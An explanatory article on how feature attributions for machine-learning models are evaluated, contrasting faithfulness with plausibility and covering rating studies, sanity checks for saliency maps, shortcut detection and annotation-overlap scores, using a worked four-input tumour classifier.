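# Evaluating feature attributions: human judgement, automated tests, and when the relevant inputs must be known

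## What an evaluation of feature attributions has to establish

A feature attribution gives each input of a machine-learning model a score for its contribution to a single prediction. The inputs can be the pixels of an image, the words of a film review, the columns of a loan application or the points of a time series. Software usually draws the scores as a heatmap over the input, with the strongest colour on the highest score. Attributions are among the most common ways of explaining a model after training, as Baer, Zhang and colleagues note in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026).

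People act on these scores. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) mentions a clinician who checks whether a model's diagnosis rests on medical evidence, and a developer who traces a wrong prediction back to a misleading feature. If the attribution is wrong, the clinician may trust the diagnosis for the wrong reasons and the developer may fix the wrong thing. Lenders in the United States must by law state their principal reasons for refusing an applicant, and some people have proposed generating those reasons from attributions.

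*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) sets out the mathematics of several families of methods for computing the scores. Gradient methods take the partial derivative of the output with respect to each input, ∂f/∂xᵢ, which measures how fast the output changes when that input changes slightly. Integrated Gradients, a refinement, averages this derivative along a straight path from a reference input to the actual one, then multiplies the average by the change in that input along the path. Occlusion methods remove an input, or a patch of inputs, and record how far the output falls. Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, credit each input with the average change in output when it is added, taken over every possible order of adding the inputs one at a time. LIME approximates the model near one input. It makes many randomly altered copies of that input,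 weights them by their closeness to the original, fits a linear model to the outputs and uses its coefficients as the scores.

Many of these methods must replace an absent input with something else, such as black pixels, a blur or a zero. The scores depend on this replacement value, often called the baseline. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the function f = x₁·x₂ at the point where both inputs equal 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each input a score of 1/2. With a baseline of (1, 0), it gives the first input 0 and the second input 1, because only the second input changes. Both calculations are correct. Attributions often disagree on real models too. The same survey cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, where the median rank correlation between attributions of the same prediction was below 0.5. Someone who has to choose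 one attribution needs a way to tell which to believe.

### A tumour classifier with four inputs

It helps to have a model small enough to read in full. Suppose that a classifier scores medical scans for signs of a tumour. It has four inputs, each either present (1) or removed (0), so that the replacement value is 0. The score is

f = 0.5·x₁ + 0.3·max(x₂, x₃).

All four inputs are present in this scan, so f = 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. With all of them removed, f = 0. The term max(x₂, x₃) equals 1 when at least one of the two lesion patches is present, so adding the other does not change f. The background, x₄, does not appear in the formula.

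| Input | What it is | Attribution A | Attribution B |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | hospital timestamp | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| x₂ | first lesion patch | 0.4 | 0.15 |
| x₃ | second lesion patch | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| x₄ | background | 0 | 0 |

Attribution B gives the Shapley values. The timestamp raises the score by 0.5 whenever it is added. Whichever of the two patches is added first raises the score by 0.3, and the other adds nothing. Each patch comes first in half of the orders, so each receives 0.15. Attribution A follows no formula. Its numbers are the kind a doctor would like to see, with 0.7 of the 0.8 on the lesion and very little on the timestamp, which has no medical meaning, but most of the model's score comes from the timestamp.

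Both lists add up to 0.8, so both satisfy completeness, the requirement that the scores sum to the difference between the actual output and the output at the reference. Many attribution methods satisfy this requirement, but here it does not distinguish a good attribution from a bad one.

Real images can also contain cues like the timestamp. Researchers have reported markers and border artefacts in skin-lesion images that a classifier can exploit. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) reproduced the problem by pasting pictures of clothing onto unrelated backgrounds and adding a coloured square in the corner that correlated with the correct class. As they strengthened the correlation, a standard image classifier became more accurate on test pictures with the same correlation and less accurate on pictures with randomly assigned squares, because it had learned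 to rely on the square.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

A doctor would choose A and a reader of the formula would choose B, because they would be judging different qualities. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion paper on explaining models that process language, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that research on explanations repeatedly conflates these qualities, which they call plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness, which some authors call "correctness" or "fidelity", is how accurately it reflects the reasoning by which the model reached its prediction. Many authors, including Dembinsky and colleagues, make plausibility measurable by defining it as agreement with marks that people have made on the input. Attribution A is plausible but unfaithful, while B is faithful but a doctor would find it implausible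 and probably alarming.

"Reasoning" is a vague term for what a network computes, and more recent definitions replace it with something an evaluator can observe. For Shanklin and colleagues, a faithful attribution accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) has a stricter definition, under which an attribution is faithful if its scores predict the observed effects of a chosen set of interventions (ways of altering the input) to within a chosen tolerance. The definition also requires that training has prepared the model for the altered inputs, since otherwise the effects may occur because those inputs are unlike the ones it was trained on. For the tumour classifier, an evaluator would have to say in advance which removals count and how large an error in the predicted change is acceptable.

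Defined this way, faithfulness is a matter of degree, and Jacovi and Goldberg recommend treating it as one. An attribution summarizes a complicated function in a few numbers and must lose information, so it will misdescribe the model for some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg complain that researchers too often find one such input and declare the whole method unfaithful. Users need to know whether a method is faithful enough for a certain model and task, or for a certain region of inputs.

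The distinction matters partly because there is little evidence so far that plausible attributions are usually faithful. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) compared plausibility and faithfulness on e-SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which people had highlighted the words that justify the right answer. For each of several language models, it took the highest-scoring fifth of the words and measured how much they overlapped with the human highlights and how often they preserved the model's prediction better than a random set of equal size. The correlation between the two measures was below 0.04 in absolute value for every model. With about 400 examples per model, the test could have missed a correlation smaller than about 0.14, and it covers a single dataset. Changing how words were removed also moved the faithfulness measure by more than 40 percentage points in some cases, and noise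 of that size would weaken any correlation. Even so, a strong link between plausibility and faithfulness looks unlikely on these data.

Dembinsky and colleagues studied explanation-guided learning, which trains models using regions that people have marked as important. One version penalises a model when its attributions fall outside those regions. In their experiments, this penalty raised a measure of agreement with the marked object by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by 1.6 points at most. Training the model on pictures that showed only the object raised accuracy more, by up to 4.8 points. Better agreement with the marked region did not reliably bring higher faithfulness in tests that altered the input. A developer who looked only at the penalised models' heatmaps would have overestimated how much the models had changed.

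Whether a misleading explanation is dangerous depends on how it is used. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's estimate of the risk that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and who assumes the explanation shows how the model actually reached its estimate. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because an implausible one would have made the judge hesitate.

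### Relevant to the model, relevant to the task

The two qualities rest on different meanings of the word "relevant". An input is relevant to the model if the model's output depends on it, and relevant to the task if a knowledgeable person would use it to reach the right answer. In the tumour example, the lesion patches are relevant to both the model and the task, the background is relevant to neither, and the timestamp is relevant only to the model.

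In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022), Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues similarly distinguish model-centric attribution, which concerns what a particular model uses, from data-centric attribution, which concerns how informative an input is in the data, whatever the model. The two can differ because a model can predict well from only a few of the informative inputs, or overfit and depend on inputs that carry no information. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (AAAI 2026), Cai, Ardoin and colleagues add that standard learning theory does not guarantee that a trained model will use every informative input in proportion to its true importance. For instance, if two inputs carry the same information, the model may ignore one of them completely.

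A feature can be informative in the data without being relevant to the task. If one hospital treats most of the tumour patients, its timestamp carries information about who has a tumour. But a doctor would refuse to diagnose from the timestamp, and a model that relied on it would fail at another hospital.

People generally know what is relevant to the task. Radiologists can outline a lesion, and any fluent reader can pick out the words that make a review hostile. But a faithful attribution identifies what is relevant to the model, and radiologists have no special knowledge of that. When an attribution differs from a radiologist's outline, either the attribution is wrong or the model is relying on the wrong part of the image, and the difference alone is not enough to determine which. Attributions are often meant to reveal the second problem.

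Jacovi and Goldberg also conclude that an explanation should work for wrong predictions as well as right ones, and that an evaluation based on people's view of the correct evidence brings in their view of what the model *should* do. If the tumour classifier gives 0.8 to a harmless lesion, the doctor's knowledge of lesions cannot show where the 0.8 came from.

### The evaluation paradox

The obvious way to check an attribution is to compare it with what the model does, but this requires precise knowledge of the model's behaviour, and people want attributions because they lack that knowledge. Cai and colleagues call this the paradox of explanation evaluation. Jacovi and Goldberg had made nearly the same argument in 2020. They wrote that interpretation would be unnecessary if people understood the model, and concluded that human judgements of an explanation's quality measure plausibility and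 should not be used to evaluate faithfulness.

The paradox is less serious than it sounds, because an evaluator can know part of a model's behaviour without knowing all of it. Anyone who can run a model can find its output for any one input, but finding its outputs for all inputs is often impractical. The tumour classifier has only 16 possible inputs, so a table could list them all. Twenty features that are each present or absent make about a million combinations, which is roughly where Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for computing exact Shapley values, and a photograph has far more than twenty pixels. An attribution is a short summary of such a table, and an evaluator can check it on a few inputs without knowing the rest.

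Most of the field tests an attribution by altering the input where it assigns high scores, running the model again and checking whether the output changes as it should. Cai and colleagues describe this as a compromise with the paradox. The evidence is indirect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, points out that every test of faithfulness uses a proxy because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, and that these proxies depend on different assumptions and can give different results.

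A second difficulty remains even when a model's behaviour is known on every input. The formula f = x₁·x₂ is completely specified, yet (1/2, 1/2) and (0, 1) are both defensible attributions, because they measure change from different starting points. So when researchers write that feature attribution has no ground truth, they may be relying on two separate facts: nobody knows how a large model behaves across all its inputs, and complete knowledge would still leave open how to divide the credit when inputs work together. Testing can help with the first problem, but the second requires deciding what a score is supposed to mean. An evaluator who skips that decision may mark down an attribution for failing to measure something its method was not designed to measure.

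### Who judges, and who must know the relevant inputs

Baer and colleagues distinguish human-based evaluation, which measures some effect on people such as their understanding, from functional evaluation, which scores the attribution by computation and involves no people. Both kinds include methods that require knowing which inputs are relevant and methods that don't. A doctor needs this knowledge to judge a heatmap, but a person can try to predict a model's output from an attribution without it. Among automated tests, deleting pixels requires only the model, while the result of comparing a heatmap with a radiologist's outline depends entirely on what the radiologist knew.

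Two questions sort the cases better. Does a person do the judging? And must someone know the relevant inputs beforehand?

| | Someone must know the relevant inputs | Nobody needs to know them |
|---|---|---|
| **A person judges** | Rating by eye: a doctor looks at A and B and says which makes more sense | Forward simulation: a person sees the scan and the attribution and predicts the model's output |
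| **A program computes the score** | Overlap with annotations: the program compares the highest scores with the lesion that a radiologist has outlined | Removal test: the program removes inputs and compares the change in output with what the scores imply |

The columns matter more than the rows for faithfulness. Evaluations in the left column nearly always use knowledge of what is relevant to the task, so they measure plausibility, whether a doctor or a program does the scoring. Sarpong and Commey criticise overlap scores on this ground, since an attribution can match the human outline perfectly while the model relies on something outside it. The exception is when the evaluator knows what is relevant to the *model*, for instance after planting a feature in the training data and confirming that the model uses it.

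An evaluation in the right column does not need such knowledge, but it has other requirements. Sarpong and Commey list what each common measure requires beyond the attribution and the model. Several automated tests on their list need a replacement value or a distribution of random alterations, which the evaluator has to choose. Forward simulation needs participants who cannot simply guess the answer, so Baer and colleagues had 200 people predict a simulated classifier's decisions about artificial time series, where neither domain knowledge nor a trained eye helped.

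Sorting by both questions also resolves an apparent inconsistency in Jacovi and Goldberg. They exclude human judgement from the evaluation of faithfulness, but a page later they list forward simulation, which needs people, among the ways to test it. Their objection applies only to people who rate the *quality* of an explanation. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output rather than rate the explanation, and their predictions are checked against the actual output. Gevaert and colleagues place both rating and predicting under human evaluation and describe the results as inherently subjective. That description fits the doctor's impression of A better than it fits a count of correct predictions.

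The best-known classification, which is older than all of these, comes from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), which proposed three kinds of evaluation for interpretability in general. Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing the real task, such as doctors using them to diagnose patients. Human-grounded evaluation also uses people but simplifies the task, so that lay people can take part at lower cost. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people and relies on a formal proxy for quality.

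This scheme covers the first of the two questions, along with how realistic the task is, but not the second. Its examples of human-grounded evaluation include a forced choice, in which participants pick the better of two explanations, and forward simulation. The forced choice is still rating by eye, although it produces a number, and a panel of doctors would choose A. Forward simulation belongs in the other column. Functionally-grounded evaluation also falls in both columns, since overlap with annotations and removal tests can both be done without participants.

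Application-grounded evaluation does not fit into a single cell, because it measures how well people do their work. Doshi-Velez and Kim regard success there as strong evidence, since it directly tests whether the system serves its purpose. Jacovi and Goldberg respond with a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust predictions that come with highlighted commas, and their decisions improve, although the highlights have no connection to how the model works. The same problem arises with any explanation that only looks better when the model is correct. Better diagnoses would show that an attribution is useful to doctors but not that it is faithful, and a developer who wants to know about the timestamp needs a faithful attribution.

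Much published work falls in the upper left of the table. The systematic review *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) found that one paper in three evaluated its explanations only with anecdotal evidence, meaning individual examples that look convincing. One in five included a user study.

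## Inspecting attributions and asking people to rate them

The simplest way to evaluate attributions is to look at some and decide whether they make sense. Often a method's inventors do this themselves, and publish their heatmaps beside those from other methods. Zhu, Wulff and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-Free Explanation for Driving Action Prediction*, did this for a model that predicts from a photograph of the road what a car could do next. In a scene where the model predicted "move forward", they criticised one heatmap for marking a flower bed and a distant traffic sign, which they considered unrelated, and preferred their own because it looked clearer. A good driver would ignore the flower bed, but we can't tell from the photograph whether the model did.

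Outside judges have no stake in the method, and a careful study design can protect them from several other biases. But they still know no more than the inventors about which inputs the model uses.

### Running a rating study

The evaluator first draws cases at random from data the model has not trained on, because heatmaps vary a lot from case to case and a few hand-picked ones can make almost any method look good. The draw should include wrong predictions, because when a classifier correctly predicts "dog", any map that covers the dog looks right. At this step the evaluator needs the correct answers to identify wrong predictions, but does not need to know which inputs are relevant.

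*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper in which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME, selects a small set of inputs whose explanations together cover the features that matter most to the model, instead of drawing inputs at random. People who saw explanations selected this way picked the better of two classifiers more often than people who saw randomly chosen ones. This method is good for finding faults in a model, but it is a poor way to estimate how good the attributions are, because the attributions determine which inputs are selected.

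People who rate attributions must know the task in as much detail as the model's answer requires. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, a technical review by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), gives the example of a questionnaire about a classifier that recognises bullmastiffs. A layperson may reward a map that highlights features common to all dogs, while someone who knows the breed would look for the features that distinguish a bullmastiff. But even the expert only knows how people recognise the breed. If the model relies on the dogs' collars, the expert will probably mark down a map that correctly highlights them.

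Wang and colleagues also complain that such studies are slow, expensive and hard to reproduce, since each one recruits different people. They illustrate the expense with the median wage on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, which was about two dollars an hour in 2017, though expert raters such as radiologists charge more.

Judges who know which map comes from the new method may favour it, so the evaluator hides the names and shuffles the positions. *Evaluating the performance of the LIME and Grad-CAM explanation methods* (2020) hid the names in a test with a classifier of LEGO images. Ten participants each saw ten images, each with one explanation from LIME and one from Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM combines the feature maps in a network's last convolutional layer, weighted by their gradients, into a coarse heatmap. Participants chose the explanation that made them trust the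 system more, and on average 80% preferred Grad-CAM. The experimenters also hid the model's prediction so that its correctness would not influence the choice. But an attribution explains a particular output, so a judge who doesn't know the output can only say which map looks like a sensible way to view the picture.

An evaluator can ask people to choose between two attribution maps or to rate each one. A forced choice is quick, but judges must pick one map even when both are wrong. A rating scale lets them reject both. Either way, judges rely on their knowledge of the task.

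A forced choice is more informative when it has a right answer. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, crowd workers with a basic knowledge of religion compared two classifiers that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. One was 94.0% accurate on further posts from the same collection but only 57.3% accurate on web pages from elsewhere, because it relied on details such as author names. The researchers had removed many such words from the other classifier's training data, and it scored 88.6% and 69.0% on the same two tests. After reading LIME explanations of both, most workers correctly predicted that the cleaned classifier would do better in the real world. However, they were choosing between models rather than explanations, and a simple baseline explanation also led most workers to the right choice, though less often than LIME did.

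Finally, the evaluator measures how much the judges agree. An average rating means little if they disagree, but strong agreement may only reflect shared expectations. In another LIME experiment, crowd workers marked words that the religion classifier should not use. They marked about 200 words on average, and at least half of the workers agreed on 174 of them. They could agree because they all knew roughly what the posts were about. Similarly, ten radiologists would probably all prefer attribution A for the tumour classifier, even though it is unfaithful.

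### Huskies, wolves and football shots

*Why Should I Trust You?* also contains the best-known study of this kind, which used a deliberately badly trained classifier of wolves and huskies. In its 20 training photographs, every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal.

The experimenters showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight were correct, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered again. Three independent evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned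 the snow or the background.

| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations probably helped, but the design makes it hard to say how much. No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, both mistakes suggested snow as the reason, and nearly half of the students had already suspected it. The study also can't show whether the attributions were faithful or just right by luck, since a program that always highlighted the background might have persuaded the students just as well. The experimenters knew that snow was the real reason because they had checked the classifier's predictions on the 60 photographs.

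Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, collected ratings on a larger scale and with more safeguards. Their model estimates the probability that a football shot will score. They trained it on 21,337 shots from the top leagues of England, Spain, Germany and France, then used KernelSHAP, a sampling method that approximates Shapley values, to explain its predictions for 1,050 shots from the Italian league. A psychologist helped design the questions. The researchers recruited people who knew football and ran pilot studies, in which participants tended to give the same explanation a similar score when they saw it again.

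Each of 175 participants judged 30 shots, so that every explanation had five raters. They saw the players' positions, the predicted probability, and arrows showing how much each feature raised or lowered that probability. They rated their agreement with the prediction and with the explanation separately, each from 1 to 5, and could flag features whose scores seemed wrong. Separate ratings matter because someone who thinks a shot was easier than the model estimated might otherwise rate the explanation lower for that reason.

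Stradiotti and colleagues then dropped 26 participants who had failed an attention check, rated every explanation the same or never flagged a feature. They also removed explanations on which the raters disagreed strongly, and counted each remaining explanation as low-quality if its average rating was below 3. Participants had flagged 1.8 features on average in low-quality explanations and 0.7 in the others. This suggests that people disliked an explanation because particular scores looked wrong to them. However, the comparison is partly circular, since the same people gave both the ratings and the flags. Excluding everyone who never flagged a feature may have made the remaining raters more critical than football fans in general.

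The ratings were hard to predict. The researchers trained a program to predict which explanations people would rate poorly from the attribution scores and computed measures of faithfulness and stability. Given one well-rated and one poorly rated explanation, it ranked them correctly about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A football fan knows that a shot from close range is more likely to go in. If an attribution gives distance a small score, the fan can object, but can't tell from the score whether the attribution understates the model's use of distance or the model relies on distance too little. Stradiotti and colleagues accept this limit, treating people's approval as one part of an explanation's quality and computing faithfulness separately.

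### Why approval is weak evidence of faithfulness

Confirmation bias is the tendency to accept evidence that fits what one already believes. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that it affects visual evaluations like their own, because judges favour maps close to their expectations and may penalise maps that reflect the network better. For example, a judge who expects a classifier to rely on the animal will approve of any map that covers the animal.

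Some methods produce such maps almost regardless of the model. Guided Backpropagation computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, and the result looks like a crisp drawing of the object. Wang and colleagues describe a model that classifies a husky as a wolf because of the snow. Guided Backpropagation partly reconstructs the input picture, so it can still highlight the husky. The map then looks reasonable but doesn't show that the snow caused the mistake.

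Smoother maps also tend to look better, but they aren't necessarily more accurate. SmoothGrad, on which Zhu and colleagues base part of their method, adds random noise to the input many times, computes a gradient map for each noisy copy and averages the maps. Suppose the tumour classifier's inputs can take any value and the first lesion patch is slightly brighter than the second, with x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0.98. The term max(x₂, x₃) then equals x₂, so the gradient is (0.5, 0.3, 0, 0). If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.15, the second patch is brighter in nearly half of the copies, and the averaged gradient is about (0.5, 0.16, 0.14, 0).

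A doctor would probably prefer the averaged map, because both patches belong to the lesion. That map correctly describes the model's average sensitivity across inputs close to this scan. But the rougher map correctly shows that a tiny change to the second patch has no effect on the model's output for the scan itself. Zhu and colleagues judged their smoothed maps by eye and also tested them by removing high-scoring parts of the image. They concede that no ground truth exists for which pixels are noise.

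Visual inspection is also a poor way to tune an attribution method. In *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019) switch off the neurons that contribute least to a prediction before computing the gradient. The maps change with the number of neurons switched off, and they report that they could not tell by eye which setting best captured what the network uses, so they chose one with an automated test. They also warn that some of the maps people find easiest to interpret, including those of Guided Backpropagation, do badly on such tests.

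### Checking whether the map depends on the model

A saliency map, which is an attribution drawn as a heatmap, may look right without reflecting the model. One precaution is to change the model drastically and see whether the map changes too. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes two tests based on this idea.

The weight test starts with a trained network and its attribution map for some input. The evaluator replaces the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers and recomputes the map for the same input, then repeats this layer by layer towards the input until no learned weights remain. A variant randomises only one layer and leaves the others intact. After each change, the evaluator compares the new map with the original using a similarity measure, such as the rank correlation between their scores. If the map hardly changes once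 the network has lost what it learned, it can't have depended on that learning.

In the label test, the evaluator shuffles the training labels so that pictures no longer match their categories, then trains a new network of the same design on them. Adebayo and colleagues trained until the network had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels, though it did no better than guessing on new pictures. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. A method that produces the same maps for both networks can't be explaining the relation between pictures and labels.

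Neither test requires knowing which inputs are relevant. The weight test requires access to the network's weights, which users of a commercial service may not have. The label test requires the training data and a second round of training.

Suppose that randomising the tumour classifier's weights changes its formula to 0.1·x₁ + 0.6·max(x₂, x₃). The Shapley values then change from (0.5, 0.15, 0.15, 0) to (0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0). If a doctor had drawn up attribution A from medical knowledge alone, it would stay at (0.1, 0.4, 0.3, 0) and fail the weight test. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because a faulty method can also respond to the new weights. For example, a program that computed the Shapley values and then swapped the timestamp's and background's scores would pass, even though its scores would suggest that the background mattered and the timestamp didn't.

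In Adebayo and colleagues' experiments, plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation's output by Grad-CAM's. The maps from these two methods stayed almost the same however much of the network the researchers randomised. In the label test, Guided Backpropagation's maps of handwritten digits changed somewhat but still gave positive scores to most of the digit, so a person could have taken them for sensible explanations.

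Integrated Gradients had mixed results. When the researchers randomised the top layers, many of its scores changed sign and the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero. But the outline of a bird remained visible after they randomised several blocks of layers, and a rank correlation that ignored signs stayed high. A linear model helps explain why. In such a model, with a black baseline, Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's brightness by its weight. If the weights are random, black pixels still score zero and bright ones usually don't, so the object's shape survives. The researchers also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a classical image-processing tool that uses no model or training data. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to that output.

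Later work has questioned how much failing the weight test shows about a method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the images in the dataset. On a picture with a single prominent object, a trained network and a random one may produce similar maps because there is little else to highlight. The paper's experiments instead used pictures containing more than one object, with models trained to classify only one of them. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps differed visibly from those of a random network. Both methods passed, so this version of the test gave no reason to prefer plain gradients.

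This weakens the case against Guided Backpropagation, but the original failures still show that its maps can be nearly useless for telling a trained network from a random one on ordinary photographs. The similarity measure is another weakness, because whether Integrated Gradients passes depends on whether the evaluator takes the signs of the attributions into account.

Researchers still use the weight test, and some draw stronger conclusions from it than it supports. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised an image classifier's weights layer by layer, found little similarity between the attribution maps before and after, and took this as a sign that the model uses the highlighted regions. The result supports only the weaker claim that the maps depend on the weights.

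### Shortcuts nobody suspects

Judges' knowledge matters most when a model relies on something that nobody has thought of. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) use the motivating example of an engineer who receives a model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays. The model relies on a hospital tag in the corner of the images, which the engineer has no reason to suspect, and they ask whether attributions would alert her to it.

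The researchers built models with known shortcuts by adding a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. To check whether a model had learned the shortcut, they added the same signal to images it had assigned to other classes and counted how often it switched to the signal's class. They called a model "spurious" if it switched more than 85% of the time and "normal" if it switched less than 10% of the time for every signal.

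When the researchers knew about the tag and looked at images that contained it, the attributions marked it. On hand X-rays, the maps had a visual similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to an ideal map that marked only the tag, on a scale where identical pictures score 1. But maps of normal models, which ignored the tag, also scored 0.46 to 0.61. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted could easily conclude that a normal model relied on it. With the blurred background, the methods did poorly even when the researchers knew what to look for.

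They then ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated whether they would recommend dog-breed classifiers for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one of two groups about possible spurious signals. Some participants saw only predictions, and others saw one of three kinds of explanation: SmoothGrad heatmaps, scores for the model's dependence on concepts such as stripes (a method called TCAV), or the training images that had most influenced a prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

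| Participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation led unwarned participants to reject the spurious models. Even with a warning, only those who saw concept scores did so. "Ineffective" may be slightly too strong for the heatmaps, since unwarned participants who saw them gave the spurious models a median rating of 3 rather than 4, a result the researchers mark as statistically significant. The heatmaps seem to have caused some doubt, but 3 is the middle of the scale, and a hospital that received this advice might well install the model.

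Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied the same year in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, where they argued that the information is in the heatmaps but people often can't see it. They replaced the human judge with a classifier. For each kind of shortcut, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that didn't, then trained the classifier to tell from a heatmap which kind of model had produced it. They tested the classifier on 60 unseen models, using simple pictures of geometric shapes. It was right 80% of the time when the shortcut was a small square in the corner, 83% for a stripe and 72% for random noise over the whole image, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was between 84% and 90% on pictures that belonged to the affected class but did not contain the shortcut, so the shortcut left traces in the heatmaps even when it was absent from the picture.

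Cardozo and colleagues also criticised the earlier paper's automated measures. One measure compares the heatmaps that a spurious model and a normal model produce for signal-free images, and high similarity is supposed to mean that an engineer would notice nothing. Cardozo and colleagues tested it on artificial heatmaps, where a perfect explanation scored 0.991 and pure noise scored 0.996. Because the measure hardly separates the two, it is weak evidence of what an engineer could notice. This objection doesn't apply to the study with 200 people, which is the stronger evidence.

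The reply is less useful to an engineer than one would expect from its accuracy figures. The program learned from thousands of heatmaps labelled to show which models had the shortcut, and its test models had the same shortcut. An engineer with one suspicious model has no such labels. To train the program to detect reliance on the hospital tag, someone would have had to think of hospital tags first.

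The husky study seems to show the opposite, since almost all of its students eventually named the snow. But this was easier for them because snow is visible and easy to name, the ten predictions included two telling mistakes, and a machine learning course had taught them to look for this kind of fault. Adebayo and colleagues reconcile the evidence by concluding that attributions can help identify reliance on a *visible* signal that the user already suspects. They advise computing the attribution for images that contain the suspected signal, and for the class associated with it.

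### Turning an impression into a test

That advice limits inspection to suggesting hypotheses for other tests to check, which is still useful. An engineer who sees 0.5 on the timestamp in attribution B can hypothesise that the tumour classifier relies on it. Removing the timestamp from the scan lowers the classifier's score from 0.8 to 0.3, and adding it to an otherwise empty input raises the score from 0 to 0.5. To check a whole dataset, the engineer can paste the timestamp onto scans that the model classifies as healthy and count how many it then classifies as tumours, as Adebayo and colleagues did to confirm their shortcuts. None of these checks uses the attribution, so they work even if it was right only by luck. Attribution A, with only 0.1 on the timestamp, would probably not have prompted any of them.

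## Scoring attributions against human annotations

Human annotations can be reused to score any number of attributions, whereas a rating study needs new judgements for every new batch of heatmaps. Someone who knows the task marks the relevant inputs once, for instance by drawing a box around each dog or selecting the words that make a review hostile, and a program then compares each attribution with those marks. The scoring is repeatable and takes little work, and a heatmap doesn't score higher for looking crisp. But the marks still depend on knowing what is relevant to the task, as raters' judgements do.

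### From marks to a number

*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced one of the simplest scores, the pointing game. The evaluator picks an object category in the picture, such as "dog", computes the attribution map for that category and finds its highest point. If that point lies on an annotated dog, the result is a hit; otherwise it is a miss. The accuracy for a category is hits / (hits + misses), and the final score is the average over categories. Zhang and colleagues also counted points up to 15 pixels outside the marked region as hits, to make the comparison fair to methods with very coarse maps.

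The pointing game ignores everything except the highest point. *Score-CAM* (2019), which introduced a heatmap method of that name, measured how much of the whole map falls inside the marked region R:

share inside = (sum of aᵢ over the inputs in R) / (sum of aᵢ over all inputs),

where aᵢ is the score of input i. If some scores are negative, the evaluator first has to drop them or take absolute values.

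Other measures compare R with the set S of inputs whose scores exceed a threshold the evaluator chooses. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of inputs in both S and R divided by the number in at least one of them. It is 1 when the sets are identical and 0 when they don't overlap. Precision is the fraction of S that lies in R, recall is the fraction of R that lies in S, and F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall). For pictures with annotated boxes, Wang and colleagues describe keeping the pixels above 20% of the map's maximum, drawing a box around the largest connected part, and computing the IoU between that box and the annotated one.

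Suppose that a radiologist outlines the lesion in the tumour example, so that R contains x₂ and x₃.

| Score | Attribution A | Attribution B |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | hit (highest score on x₂) | miss (highest score on x₁) |
| Share inside | 0.7/0.8 = 87.5% | 0.3/0.8 = 37.5% |
| IoU, keeping scores above 50% of the maximum | 1 | 0 |
| F1, same threshold | 1 | 0 |
| IoU, keeping scores above 20% of the maximum | 2/3 | 2/3 |
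| F1, same threshold | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Attribution A scores as well as or better than B on every measure, although B is the faithful attribution, because none of the formulas include the model f. Gevaert and colleagues define an attribution metric as a function of the model, the input, the attribution and the output class, but an annotation score doesn't use the model. If someone replaced the tumour classifier with a model that used only the background, attribution A would still score 87.5%.

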